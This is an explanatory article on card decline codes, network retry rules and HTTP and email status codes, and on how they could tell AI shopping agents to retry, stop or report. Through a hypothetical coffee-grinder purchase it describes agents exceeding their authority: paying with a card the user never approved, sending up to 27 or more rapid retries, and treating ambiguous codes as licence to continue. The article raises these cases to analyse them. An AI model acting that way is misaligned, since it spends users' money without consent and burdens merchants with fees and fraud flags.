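# How Payment Declines Can Tell AI Agents to Retry, Stop or Report

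## How an agent's payment is made and who can refuse it

A payment decline is a refusal of an attempt to pay, by any party entitled to refuse it. A payment can be declined because an account is short of money, a buyer mistypes an expiry date, or a bank suspects fraud. The buyer who dealt with the decline used to be a person in most cases, but since 2025 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, have begun to shop as well. An agent searches for a product, fills a cart, pays and reports back. When the payment fails, the agent has to decide whether to try again, change something, or stop and tell the user.

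Meta said in October 2026 that shopping was the most common use of its personal agent, Muse, and that purchases averaged more than $200. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) called the early results from Muse a wake-up call for merchants. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay by card. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) said that payment and risk systems need to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. When they don't, the purchase is declined or cancelled, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

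For example, a user asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most $150 and to pay with card A. The user's wallet, the service that stores cards and releases them for payment, also holds card B, which the user didn't mention. The user then goes off to do something else.

### The protocols and card programmes

No single protocol yet covers a full purchase across the whole web, according to Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts an industry working group on agent commerce. Each of the main protocols handles a part.

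The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, sets out how an agent opens, changes and completes a checkout with a merchant. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page also lists Meta as one of the protocol's builders and links to a specification dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI had built ACP around Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature, but closed that feature in March 2026 after what the market research firm Forrester called lackluster performance. OpenAI now advises most developers to send buyers to the merchant's own checkout.

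Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several large retailers, and Google launched it in January 2026. It covers more of the shopping process, from the product catalogue to the checkout. According to PPC Land's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe join UCP Tech Council* (2026), those five companies joined its steering body that April.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works inside a shopping protocol such as UCP. It adds mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay, and the parties to the payment check them. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, where two working groups are to continue developing it from version 0.2.

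Visa's programme is Visa Intelligent Commerce. Its companion, the Trusted Agent Protocol, lets an agent sign its web requests so that a merchant can tell whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay. Visa counted hundreds of completed pilot transactions in December 2025, and Birch notes that it announced live transactions in July 2026.

Mastercard's programme is called Agent Pay. In March 2026, Mastercard was still describing a test of it with the bank Santander as short of a commercial rollout. By October, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) described it as a tool that agents like Muse use to pay retailers and even parking tickets.

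Roberts also reports a remark by Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, that he and others in the industry had expected a year earlier that agent commerce would be built on protocols such as ACP, but that consumer agents like Muse and dots have driven adoption instead. This shift affects what an agent learns from a decline. ACP and UCP define structured error messages, but a ChatGPT Wallet payment can go through the merchant's existing checkout, where the agent may get only the text shown to human shoppers.

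### From the agent to the bank and back

Suppose the agent has found a grinder for $139 at a small kitchen shop. To buy it, the agent needs a payment credential, meaning a card number or a token that stands for one. It is good practice to keep the real number of card A from the agent. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the charge is made to the real card.

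With that design, the user sees every total before the agent pays. AP2 also lets the user sign limits in advance and be absent when the agent pays, and OpenAI expects its own users to move towards such standing limits. The grinder purchase is made under limits signed in advance, so nobody is watching when a refusal arrives.

Under AP2, the first party that can refuse a payment is whoever checks the mandate. The wallet, which AP2 calls the credential provider, must compare the proposed payment with the user's signed limits before it releases a token. The merchant must also check the goods against a separate mandate. If delivery raises the total from $139 to $157, the payment exceeds the $150 limit and fails, whatever the balance on card A. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, never in a language model, so the same $157 request will fail again if the agent resends it. The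 checker must also return a signed receipt that records the rejection and its error.

The merchant is the next party that can refuse the payment. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* says that the shop remains the seller of record, which takes the payment and handles refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them). A shop that ships the grinder to a thief may lose both the grinder and the money, so it has good reason to run a fraud filter on each order. These filters use the buyer's network address, device and behaviour as well as the order itself. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* argues that merchants get less of this information on agent orders and that OpenAI must pass more of it along. Riskified sells fraud screening and so benefits from this concern, but OpenAI's own warning about declines supports its argument. The filter can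 also act late. A shop may accept the order, charge the card and cancel an hour later, after the agent has told the user that the grinder is on its way.

Some merchants refuse agents before any payment begins. Constantin reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. An agent blocked this way has not received a decline, so it would mislead its user by blaming the card.

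If the shop's filter passes the order, the shop sends the charge to its processor, a company such as Stripe that submits charges to the card networks and returns the answer. The processor can see the merchant's account and the credential, but not how much money is in the user's account. It can refuse a badly formed request, and under AP2 it must also verify that the credential covers this checkout, so that a token issued for the grinder cannot pay for an espresso machine.

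The network, Visa or Mastercard, links the token to card A and passes the request on. It can refuse a token that has expired or a request that falls outside the token's limits. Under AP2, it may have already checked the payment mandate when it issued the token.

The issuer, the bank that gave the user card A, comes last and approves or refuses each charge. It knows the card's balance, status and years of spending history, and it can contact the cardholder directly, but it knows much less about the errand. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks do not currently exchange information routinely about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026), which manages shared technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for exchanging this information, but said the industry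 may need further work before it can identify agent transactions consistently. For now, an issuer may see a $139 charge from an unfamiliar kitchen shop with no sign that an agent made it or that the user signed a limit of $150, so it can decline the purchase as suspected fraud even though its customer authorised it in full.

Instead of approving or declining a payment, an issuer can challenge it through 3-D Secure, which means asking the cardholder to confirm the purchase. AP2 requires this challenge to be shown to the user on a trusted screen, such as the banking app. If the user is away, the purchase stalls even though nobody has declined it.

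The answer then travels back from the issuer through the network, processor and merchant to the agent. Each company on the way may shorten it or translate it into its own terms. AP2 requires an error receipt when a mandate check fails, but its overview of the purchase journey has only one sentence on a refusal by the issuer: "In case of a decline, that can also be appropriately communicated."

### What a person does with "card declined"

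Human shoppers have managed with those two words for decades because they can work out what to do next themselves. OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*, a help page for its own paying customers, lists the usual steps: check the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address; make sure the card has funds; complete any 3-D Secure prompt; and if everything looks right, call the bank, since some banks block certain online or international payments by default. None of these steps depends on information in the decline. The shopper has the card, can look up the balance and can call the bank. The shopper also knows whether the grinder is worth the trouble and whether card B is only for groceries.

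People also get stuck when they cannot tell who refused a payment. In a forum post titled *ChatGPT payment has been declining all cards for the past week*, a ChatGPT subscriber describes trying four cards, switching browsers, reinstalling one computer, moving to another and using different accounts. The subscriber's banks all reported no problem on their side, while OpenAI's support kept saying to contact the bank. This is one customer's account, and the cause remains unknown. But an agent told only "card declined" would probably behave the same way, changing whatever it could and trying again. A person would eventually tire of this, but software can make the same attempts in seconds, and each one may look to a bank like a thief testing stolen cards.

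After a bare decline in the grinder purchase, the agent can make a retry (a new attempt with card A), make a fallback (a new attempt with card B), spend the $150 at another shop, or stop and report. The right choice depends heavily on who refused. If the issuer of card A declined for lack of funds, card B would probably work, though the user never agreed to its use. If the shop's fraud filter rejected the order, an attempt with card B will go through the same filter, and a second card is likely to make the order look more suspicious.

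### Reasons and actions

A decline that software can act on must specify why the payment failed, what may be done next, and who may do it. These answers vary independently, as some possible outcomes of the grinder purchase show.

| What happened | Reason | What may happen next | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery lifts the total to $157, above the signed limit | Policy | Choose a cheaper grinder, or raise the limit | The agent can choose again; only the user can raise the limit |
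| The bank blocks card A at foreign online shops | Policy | Lift the block, then repeat the charge | The user, through the bank |
| The bank suspects a thief | Suspected fraud | Confirm the purchase, then repeat the charge | The user confirms; the agent may then repeat |
| The wallet holds an old expiry date | Wrong data | Correct the date, then repeat the charge | The user or the wallet provider |
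| The account behind card A holds $90 | Lack of funds | Add money, or pay with card B | The user; the agent only if the user has allowed card B |
| The bank's computers do not respond | Temporary fault | Repeat the charge later | The agent, the merchant or the processor, but only one of them |

"Policy" appears in two rows with different next steps. In one, the agent can look for a cheaper grinder, but in the other it can do nothing until the user has spoken to the bank. Four rows involve repeating the charge, and in three of them somebody must first change or confirm something. The last row shows why the third question needs its own answer. If the agent and the shop's processor both act on "try again", the bank gets twice as many requests and the user may get two grinders.

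Designers of error messages often use a single list of codes that mixes actions, such as "retryable", with reasons, such as "policy" and "fraud". When the bank suspects fraud but the user can clear the suspicion with one tap in the banking app, both "fraud" and "retryable" are true, but the sender can choose only one. An agent that receives "fraud" may abandon a purchase that the user could have approved in a minute, while one that receives "retryable" may resend the payment before the user has confirmed it and make the bank more suspicious.

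Separate fields for the reason and the next action are useful because the same reason can call for different actions. After a policy refusal, the next step depends on whose policy it was. After a refusal for lack of funds, it depends on what the user has said about card B. A single list pairing each reason with one action would be simpler, since a merchant could publish it once and then send only the reason, but it would work only for reasons like an expired card, where the action is always the same. Explaining which fraud rule an order triggered would also help a thief, so a merchant may prefer to leave the reason blank. With separate fields, it can still tell the agent to stop and get the user.

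## Card decline codes and the networks' retry rules

The card networks already partly separate the reason for a decline from the action to take in response. When the issuer of card A declines the $139 charge for the grinder, it sends back a two-character response code, such as 51 for insufficient funds or 43 for a stolen card. Visa and Mastercard both carry this code in field 39 of the reply, and many codes mean the same thing on both networks. If an issuer doesn't answer a Visa purchase request within ten seconds in most regions, or five in Europe, Visa answers on its behalf and chooses the code.

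The response code gives the reason for the decline. A merchant on Visa's network has to look up the code in Visa's rules to find out what it may do next, while Mastercard can send a second code with advice. Both networks charge the acquirer (the bank or processor that connects the merchant to the network) for retries that break their rules, and the acquirer usually passes the fee on to the merchant. The agent is not a party to these rules and pays no fee, but it can make a merchant break the rules by submitting the same order repeatedly.

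### Visa's four categories

Visa's rulebook for its member banks (2024) requires an issuer to send the code that most accurately describes its reason for declining a payment. The rulebook sorts the codes into four categories, and a code's category determines how often a merchant may retry. The table gives the current limits.

| Category | Example codes | Retries allowed with the same credential |
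|---|---|---|
| 1. Issuer will never approve | 14 invalid account number; 43 stolen card; 46 closed account | None |
| 2. Issuer cannot approve at this time | 51 insufficient funds; 59 suspected fraud; 91 issuer's system not working | Up to 20 in 30 days |
| 3. Data quality | 54 expired card; N7 wrong security code | Up to 20 in 30 days, after checking the data |
| 4. Generic | 05 do not honor, and all codes not listed in another category | Up to 20 in 30 days |

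After a Category 1 code, the merchant must never send another request with the same payment credential, not even a zero-amount request to check whether the card is valid. The issuer may use these codes only for payments it will never approve, and once it has sent one, it must keep sending the same code.

Category 2 covers a wide range of problems. Four of the refusals described earlier for the grinder would fall into it: the block on foreign shops, the suspected thief, the $90 balance and the bank whose computers do not respond. All four permit the same 20 retries, but only the computer fault is likely to clear up on its own. The category also includes code 93, for a transaction that would violate a law. An agent that learned only the category would know that it could retry, but not whether retrying made sense.

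A Category 3 retry is meant to follow a correction to the data, which is simple for a mistyped security code. But in Europe the category also includes code 1A, which means the issuer wants the customer to authenticate, for example through 3-D Secure. The agent cannot complete that authentication with the data it holds.

Visa added two codes to Category 2 in April 2025, according to PayPal's *April 2025 Release Guide* (2025). Code 5C means that the issuer does not support the transaction or has blocked it. Code 9G means that the cardholder has blocked it. The description of 9G includes the words "contact cardholder", which is about as close as Visa's codes come to an instruction to involve the user. The merchant may still resend the payment 20 times without contacting anyone.

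### Fifteen retries or twenty

Processors publish two different retry limits for Visa's Categories 2 to 4. Nets' *Visa Fines on attempts to complete already declined transactions* gives 15 attempts in 30 days, with a fee from the 16th, while Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees* gives 20. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* has both figures, with 15 in its copy of Visa's rule table and 20 in the fee notes below it. A merchant could easily conclude that 15 is the limit and the fee starts at 20.

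The dates of the rules suggest that 20 is the current figure for both the retry limit and the fee threshold, and that 15 is the old figure for both. Visa's bulletin on the scheme for Latin America allowed 15 retries in 30 days and charged for the 16th, and the 2024 rulebook still allowed 15. PayPal reports that Visa raised the number to 20 on 25 May 2025 because issuers were approving more payments after the 15th retry. The fee now starts at the 21st retry.

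What counts toward the threshold is still somewhat ambiguous. *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees* (2026), from the Canadian bank TD, describes it as 20 or more failed attempts. Taken literally, this includes the original decline, so the fee would start at the 19th retry.

Since May 2025, Visa has also kept separate counts for charges cardholders initiate and charges merchants initiate, such as monthly subscription payments. A purchase an agent makes while its user is away does not clearly belong to either group. If a shop's system labelled some of the agent's attempts one way and some the other, Visa would count them separately.

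### What a forbidden retry costs

Visa charges $0.10 for each domestic retry. Its cross-border fee rose from $0.15 to $0.25 on 25 April 2026, according to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026). For declines in Category 1, the fee applies from the first retry. Merchants can pay more than the network's fee. TD, for example, charges its merchants $0.15 for domestic cards, and on 1 May 2026 it raised its rate for foreign cards from $0.23 to $0.38.

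Visa has another charge for merchants that send a lot of bad data. According to *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the processor Checkout.com, once a merchant exceeds 25,000 Category 3 declines in 30 days, Visa charges for every subsequent transaction. Only card-not-present payments, the type used in online shopping, count toward the threshold.

These fees are small compared with a $139 sale. If the kitchen shop earns $20 on a grinder, a ten-cent fee is worth paying whenever the retry has a better than 1 in 200 chance of success, ignoring other costs. The fee therefore deters a merchant that sends thousands of retries that are almost certain to fail much more than a single persistent buyer. Because the shop pays the fee, an agent has no reason to consider it unless its developer has told it to.

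### Code 57 and other changes in 2026

Code 57 means "transaction not permitted to cardholder". The 2024 rulebook put it in Category 1, but some issuers were using it incorrectly. *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026), also from Checkout.com, explains that in October 2025 Visa began converting issuers' 57 responses to 05, the generic "do not honor". Merchants could not retry a 57, but they can retry the same decline up to 20 times when it reaches them as 05.

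Since 25 October 2026, code 57 has again meant that the issuer will never approve the payment, and Checkout.com warns merchants never to retry after it. TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates* adds that Visa has reserved the code for its own use, so issuers can no longer send it. An issuer that does not allow a type of purchase now has to choose another code. The obvious choice is 5C, but that code is in Category 2, which permits 20 retries. Merchants could therefore be allowed to retry payments that the issuer has no intention of approving.

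Visa also introduced code 83 on the same date, for payments that it blocks itself because of fraud on its network. No other code can override it. TabaPay does not treat the block as final and lists code 83 in Category 2 as well.

Processors disagree about code 78, which covers new cards not yet activated and cards under a temporary block. PayPal and Kalixa put it in Category 2, but TabaPay puts it in Category 1 and says it applies to suspended or deactivated "pseudo accounts". Agents usually pay with tokens, so they may meet this code more often than human shoppers. A shop that follows Kalixa's table may retry 20 times, while one that follows TabaPay's must stop at once.

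### Mastercard's reason and advice codes

Mastercard comes closer to providing the two separate fields that an agent needs. Along with the response code, it can send a Merchant Advice Code, which indicates what the merchant should do after the decline. Mastercard's *Decline Details* lists 16 of these advice codes.

Mastercard also replaces some of the issuers' response codes with three broader ones, which come with advice for the merchant: 79 for lifecycle (the card has expired or its number is no longer valid), 82 for policy, and 83 for fraud or security. According to TabaPay's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC)*, 79 replaces codes 14 and 54, 82 replaces 57 and 62, and 83 replaces 14 and 43. Code 14, an invalid card number, can therefore become either 79 or 83.

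| Reason | Advice code | What the merchant should do |
|---|---|---|
| 79 lifecycle or 82 policy | 01 new account information available | Obtain the new card details |
| 79 lifecycle or 82 policy | 03 do not try again | Make no retry |
| 83 fraud or security | 01 new account information available | Check the card details and retry with authentication, such as 3-D Secure |
| 83 fraud or security | 03 do not try again | Make no retry |
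| 51 insufficient funds | 24 to 30 | Wait for the stated time, then retry |

The two rows for code 83 show why the pairing is useful. The issuer suspects fraud in both cases, but in one the merchant can continue once the cardholder has confirmed the purchase. However, the official meaning of advice code 01, that new account information is available, is misleading here. A developer reading only that description would not guess that the code calls for authentication after an 83, so software has to read the two codes together.

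Mastercard's codes 24 to 30 give waiting times of 1 hour, 24 hours, 2 days, 4 days, 6 days, 8 days and 10 days. To follow them, an agent only has to set a timer. But Mastercard sends these codes for recurring charges such as subscriptions, so a one-off purchase like the grinder may get only code 02, "try again later". PayPal suggests waiting 72 hours after that code.

Mastercard sends code 21, payment cancelled, when the issuer has set up a block at the cardholder's request. PayPal's *Merchant Advice Codes* translates it as "Stop recurring payment". If an agent receives this code, its user may well have asked the bank to stop this kind of charge, and retrying would go against the user's wishes as well as the bank's.

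Codes 40 and 41 describe the card and give no instruction. Code 40 means a prepaid card that cannot be topped up, and code 41 means a single-use virtual card number. Mastercard intends them for merchants that bill customers repeatedly, who can then ask for a different card before the next bill.

Merchants cannot opt out of the advice codes, and they pay for some of them. In the United States, PayPal lists a fee of $0.02 each time a merchant receives advice with decline code 79, 82 or 83, or a waiting time with code 51. The merchant pays even if its software ignores the advice or never passes it on to the agent.

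In at least one of its interfaces, used for funding transfers, Mastercard also identifies who declined the payment, returning an advice code if the issuer did and a separate network decision code if Mastercard did. One of these network codes means that Mastercard made the decision or could not reach the issuer, and that the merchant can retry. This kind of information could have helped the ChatGPT subscriber who tried four cards.

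### Mastercard's limits and fees

Mastercard has three sets of retry rules, which overlap.

The strictest rule applies to response codes 04, 14, 15, 41, 43 and 54, which cover captured, lost, stolen and expired cards as well as invalid card numbers and issuers. After any of these, the merchant must never retry the same transaction with the same card number and expiry date. PayPal notes that there is no fee per retry, but repeated abuse can lead to an investigation by Mastercard.

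Under a separate rule, a merchant pays a fee if it receives advice code 03 or 21 and had already received either code for the same card within the past 30 days. Until recently, the fee applied only if the amount also matched, so a merchant could avoid it by changing the price slightly. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* and PayPal's release guide together report that Mastercard removed this condition in Europe in May 2025 and in the United States and Canada on 1 January 2026.

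Mastercard charges its fee only if the retry is also declined, so a merchant that ignores an 03 pays no fee if the next attempt succeeds. Visa's Category 1 fee applies to any retry.

Published figures for this fee differ widely. PayPal lists it as $0.03 in the United States and Canada and $0.50 or €0.50 in most other regions. But TD raised its charge to Canadian merchants from $0.05 to $0.78 on 1 February 2026. An increase that large suggests that the network raised its own fee and that PayPal's figure for Canada is out of date, although TD may also have widened its margin.

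Finally, Mastercard limits the total number of declined attempts, whatever the reason for the decline. It allows 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days for the same card, merchant and amount, then charges $0.50 for each further retry in the United States and Canada and €0.55 in Europe. The 30-day period is rolling, according to *How can I reduce my Mastercard Excessive Authorization fee?*, a Checkout.com help page. According to Paya, Mastercard cut the daily limit from 20 declined attempts to 10 in October 2022. Visa loosened its own limit less than three years later.

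### Where the networks disagree

The networks' retry rules differ most for suspected fraud. A Visa issuer that suspects fraud sends code 59, which allows up to 20 retries. A Mastercard issuer can send code 83 with advice code 03, which allows no retries.

Visa allows retries after code 59 even if the user hasn't confirmed the purchase, so an agent that looks up the code and finds "20 retries in 30 days" may send all 20 within a minute. There is still a reasonable case for allowing retries, since a complete ban would also block purchases that the user has since confirmed in the banking app. Mastercard's two versions of code 83 work better than Visa's rule because the merchant learns from them whether authentication could help.

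Visa and Mastercard have different rules for retrying an expired card, but only when the merchant uses the old expiry date again. Visa puts code 54 in Category 3 and allows 20 retries, though retries with the old date have almost no chance of working. Mastercard includes the code among those after which a merchant must not retry, but its ban covers only the same card number with the same expiry date. If the wallet has stored the old date for card A and then fetches the new one, the merchant may try again on either network.

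When a payment is declined for insufficient funds, both networks allow retries, but only Mastercard can advise when to make them. Visa limits the number of retries and leaves the timing to the merchant. A merchant could make twenty attempts in one afternoon without breaking Visa's rule, but the later attempts would be unlikely to succeed because the account balance would probably not have increased.

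The networks also use the same numbers for different things. Code 82 on Visa means that a check of the card's security data failed, which puts it in Category 3, but on Mastercard it means a policy refusal. Code 83 concerns fraud on both networks, but Visa permits retries after it and Mastercard may forbid them. Software that receives only the number 82 must therefore know the card's brand to interpret it. An agent paying with a token might not know the brand if the wallet and the shop both leave it out.

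### How Stripe translates the codes

Most merchants do not read network codes directly. Their processor translates them, and Stripe's *Card declines* describes how this works for one of the largest. Stripe gives each decline a decline code for the reason, such as `insufficient_funds` or `expired_card`. It may add one of three advice codes:

- `do_not_try_again` means that the merchant should not use the card again for the same transaction.
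- `try_again_later` means that the issuer declined but the merchant can retry.
- `confirm_card_data` means that some of the card details are wrong and the customer needs to check them.

This design is sensible and simpler than the networks' own, because a developer does not have to know that codes 59 and 83 both concern fraud, or which brand uses which code. It also has separate fields for the reason and the action, which were needed in the grinder example.

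Stripe's three advice codes omit some of the information that the networks send. `try_again_later` doesn't include a waiting time, so an agent can't tell from it whether to wait one hour or ten days. None of the three means "ask the cardholder to authenticate". Stripe uses the decline code `authentication_required` for that, so the agent has to look for an action in the field meant for reasons. Stripe also provides the original network codes, if the network sent them, in `network_decline_code` and `network_advice_code`. A merchant's software could use these to recover the waiting time if it knows the card's brand.

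What a refusal covers can also change when Stripe translates a card network's code into its own. Suppose card A is a Mastercard and the issuer's reply includes advice code 03, which Stripe translates as `do_not_try_again`. Stripe's code rules out the card for "the same transaction". An agent could reasonably conclude that a $99 grinder from the same shop would be a new transaction and try card A again. Under Mastercard's current rule, the shop would pay a fee if that attempt also returned an 03, because the amount no longer matters.

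Stripe's suggested next steps can conflict with the networks' advice, too. For `insufficient_funds`, Stripe recommends that the customer use another payment method. For codes 24 to 30, Mastercard recommends waiting and using the same card. Both are reasonable for a human shopper, who can choose between them. But if the agent buying the grinder followed Stripe's suggestion, it would switch to card B, which the user never mentioned.

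### What a generic decline leaves out

Visa allows issuers to use a generic code only if no other code applies, but Stripe says that issuers give most declines a generic code. Visa charges issuers to discourage this. According to TabaPay, the total on which Visa bases the charge has, since 25 April 2026, also included codes that Visa converts because an issuer misused them.

An 05 decline could come from an issuer that suspects fraud, blocks foreign merchants or does not want to give its reason. The merchant may retry 20 times in any of these cases, but it has nothing to correct between attempts. It cannot ask the issuer for the reason, because issuers discuss a decline's details only with the cardholder. The user, as the cardholder, can therefore find out more than the merchant, the processor or the agent. This makes a generic decline a strong reason to contact the user, although neither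 the code nor Visa's retry rule includes that instruction.

Stripe's `generic_decline` code is even less clear about who refused the payment. It covers declines that issuers didn't explain and payments that Stripe blocked with its Radar fraud filter or its Adaptive Acceptance tool. Stripe also tells merchants to show customers a generic message for several specific decline reasons, including suspected fraud and stolen cards. So the agent may get a generic message even when Stripe knows the specific reason.

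Visa has three codes for stopped subscription payments, which specify the scope of a refusal more precisely than any others in its list. According to TabaPay, R0 stops one payment at one merchant, R1 stops all future payments at a merchant or type of merchant, and R3 stops them at every merchant for that card. Stripe has three decline codes with matching names, but its descriptions all say that the issuer declined the card "for an unknown reason" and that the customer needs to contact the issuer, so a developer would have to work out the difference from the names alone.

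### Three cards and 27 requests

The networks' limits all apply to one payment credential at a time. Suppose that the wallet in the grinder example holds three cards and that the agent has access to all of them. Stripe recommends a maximum of eight retries for a charge that permits them. The agent tries card A, gets a decline, and makes eight retries. It then does the same with the other two cards. Each card receives one first attempt and eight retries, so the shop sends:

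3 × (1 + 8) = 27 requests

Of the 27 attempts, 24 are retries. Whether they break any rule depends on the decline codes. The table assumes that all three cards belong to the same network and receive the same code every time, and that the agent makes all the attempts within a day.

| Reply to every request | Retries that break a rule | Network's fee for retries |
|---|---|---|
| Visa 51, insufficient funds | 0 | None |
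| Visa 59, suspected fraud | 0 | None |
| Visa 43, stolen card | 24 | $2.40 domestic or $6.00 cross-border |
| Mastercard 51, without advice code 03 or 21 | 0 | None |
| Mastercard 54, expired card | 24 | None, but Mastercard may investigate repeated abuse |
| Mastercard 83 with advice code 03 | 24 | $0.72 in the United States, at PayPal's rate of $0.03 |

If the cards are declined for insufficient funds, an agent can make 27 requests for one grinder, nine on each of three cards, without breaking either network's rules. The eight retries per card are well below Visa's limit of 20, and the nine declines are just below Mastercard's daily threshold of ten. The agent also stays within Stripe's recommendation on every card. Visa would allow the same 27 attempts if the declines were for suspected fraud.

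When the retries break a rule, the first retry on each card already breaks it. Stripe's figure of eight applies only to charges that permit retries, so an agent would be wrong to treat it as a general allowance. Some acquirers also block repeat attempts, so some of the 27 might never reach the network.

Twenty-seven is far below the maximum. Visa permits one first attempt and 20 retries on each credential in 30 days, or 63 requests for three cards. It also counts a token separately from the card number behind it. According to PayPal, no fee applies when a merchant tries the card number after its token is declined. A shop that held both for all three cards could send 126 requests without exceeding the limit. A wallet that issued a new token for every attempt might avoid the limit, since Visa counts attempts separately for each credential.

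Moving to another shop has a similar effect. Visa uses the merchant's identity and the amount, among other data, to decide whether two requests belong together, and Mastercard counts attempts per merchant. So if the agent leaves the kitchen shop and tries the same three cards elsewhere, the counts probably restart at zero.

Visa does have limits that apply across cards, but they are meant for a different problem. One is the threshold of 25,000 data errors. Another is a limit on card testing, in which thieves try large numbers of card details to see which ones work. Trying three genuine cards that belong to one user is not card testing. According to PayPal, transactions confirmed as card testing must not exceed 20% of the merchant's settled transactions.

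Counting attempts per credential made sense when most repeat attempts came from a merchant's billing software, which typically had one card on file for each customer. An agent with a wallet can switch credentials as easily as it can retry. When it switches from one card to another, the new attempt is a fallback, and neither network's retry limits apply to it.

At this point the agent would need a stop instruction, a machine-readable statement that it must make no further attempt and must report to the user. Even the strictest decline codes do not provide one. A Visa Category 1 code permanently rules out card A but not card B. For Mastercard's "do not try again", PayPal advises merchants to obtain another type of payment from the customer. When the customer is present at the checkout, Stripe similarly advises prompting them to try again or asking for a new payment method. If the shop's website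 does not detect that the customer is an agent, it will display that prompt, and the agent can respond with card B in a fraction of a second.

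## What HTTP status codes can and cannot say about a decline

An agent usually receives the shop's answer over HTTP, the protocol used by web pages and most online services. Each HTTP reply starts with a three-digit status code, followed by headers and usually a body of text or data. Any program that uses HTTP can read the status code, even if it wasn't built to handle card payments, so the code seems well suited to telling an agent whether to retry or stop.

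The first digit of a status code gives only a rough class. A 2 means success, a 4 means the client (the program that sent the request, here the agent) seems to have made an error, and a 5 means the server failed. Either kind of error may be temporary or permanent. *4xx Client Error*, a chapter of the current HTTP standard (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), recommends that the server use the body of its reply to explain the error and how long it is likely to last.

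### Six codes and a waiting time

Six status codes matter most for payments.

| Code | Meaning in the standards | Guidance on repeating the request |
|---|---|---|
| 402 Payment Required | None; reserved for future use | None |
| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request but refuses it | Do not repeat it automatically with the same credentials |
| 409 Conflict | The request conflicts with the current state of something on the server, such as a checkout | The user may be able to resolve the conflict and resubmit |
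| 422 Unprocessable Content | The request is well formed, but the server cannot carry out its instructions | None |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The user has sent too many requests in a given time | Wait before making a new request |
| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or under maintenance | Wait, then repeat the request |

Only 429 and 503 clearly mean that the same request may work later. With either code, the server can add a Retry-After header, which gives a number of seconds to wait or a date to wait until, according to MDN's *Retry-After*, a page from Mozilla's reference site for web developers. A shop could use this header to pass on Mastercard's waiting times. Advice code 24, which means a wait of one hour, would become `Retry-After: 3600`, and code 30, which means ten days, would become `Retry-After: 864000`. The agent would then have the waiting time that Stripe's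 `try_again_later` leaves out. But the header is optional, and it doesn't show whether another attempt is likely to succeed.

A 429 can also be hard to interpret. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced the code but let each server decide how to identify a user and what to count. The limit may cover one page, a whole server or several servers. An agent that receives a 429 from the kitchen shop therefore knows to slow down but has learned nothing about card A.

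The guidance for 403 allows a client to repeat the request with "new or different credentials", meaning login details. An agent making a payment could misread "credentials" as payment credentials and conclude that the standard permits it to try card B. Fielding and colleagues add that a server may refuse a request for reasons unrelated to the credentials, in which case a new login would not help.

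The word "automatically" in the 403 rule came from a change that Reschke (2013) proposed to the HTTP working group. The earlier text advised against any repeat with the same credentials, but a client sometimes has to change something elsewhere and then resubmit the request. For example, once the user uses the banking app to lift the bank's block on foreign shops, an identical order can succeed. MDN's *403 Forbidden* advises clients to expect the same error if they repeat a request unmodified, which is good advice as long as nothing outside the request has changed.

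### How email separates "later" from "never"

Email has a clearer rule. When a mail server refuses a message, the first digit of its reply code shows whether the sending software should try again. A 4 means the failure is temporary and a 5 means it is permanent. The IETF (2025), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, keeps this distinction in its revised specification of SMTP, the protocol for sending mail.

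Under the specification's test for choosing between the two digits, a failure is temporary if the identical command could succeed later with no change to the sender or the receiver. Software that doesn't recognise a code must go by its first digit. Software must also act on the code rather than the accompanying text, apart from a few listed exceptions.

The other digits give part of the reason, so a single email code keeps the reason separate from the action. A server can send 450 when it has temporarily blocked a mailbox for policy reasons, or 550 when it rejects a command for policy reasons. Only the 450 calls for another attempt. IANA's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry* lists longer codes that add more detail after the same first digit. An old program can use that digit to act on a new code without understanding the reason.

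Email's rules also involve the user, unlike Visa's retry rules. If a server permanently refuses a message after receiving all of it, the sending software should not try that server again until the user has reviewed the message and the reply. If a server accepts a message and later fails to deliver it, it must normally notify the sender. These two rules come close to the stop instruction that card codes lack, although the first only restricts retries to the same server.

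An HTTP status code starting with 5 means that the server failed, so it is often worth trying again, but in email the sender should not repeat a request as it stands after a code starting with 5. A developer who applied email's rule to HTTP would give up after a 503 and keep resending after a 403.

### Applying the email test to the grinder

The email test works well for outages and rate limits. If the shop's server is overloaded, the same order can go through later without anyone changing anything, so a 503 with a Retry-After header gives the agent all the information it needs. The same is true of a 429, which signals a rate limit. If the bank's computers are down, the shop could also return a 503, as long as it knows the charge did not go through. If it doesn't know, a retry could charge the user twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that keeps a repeated request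 from taking effect again.

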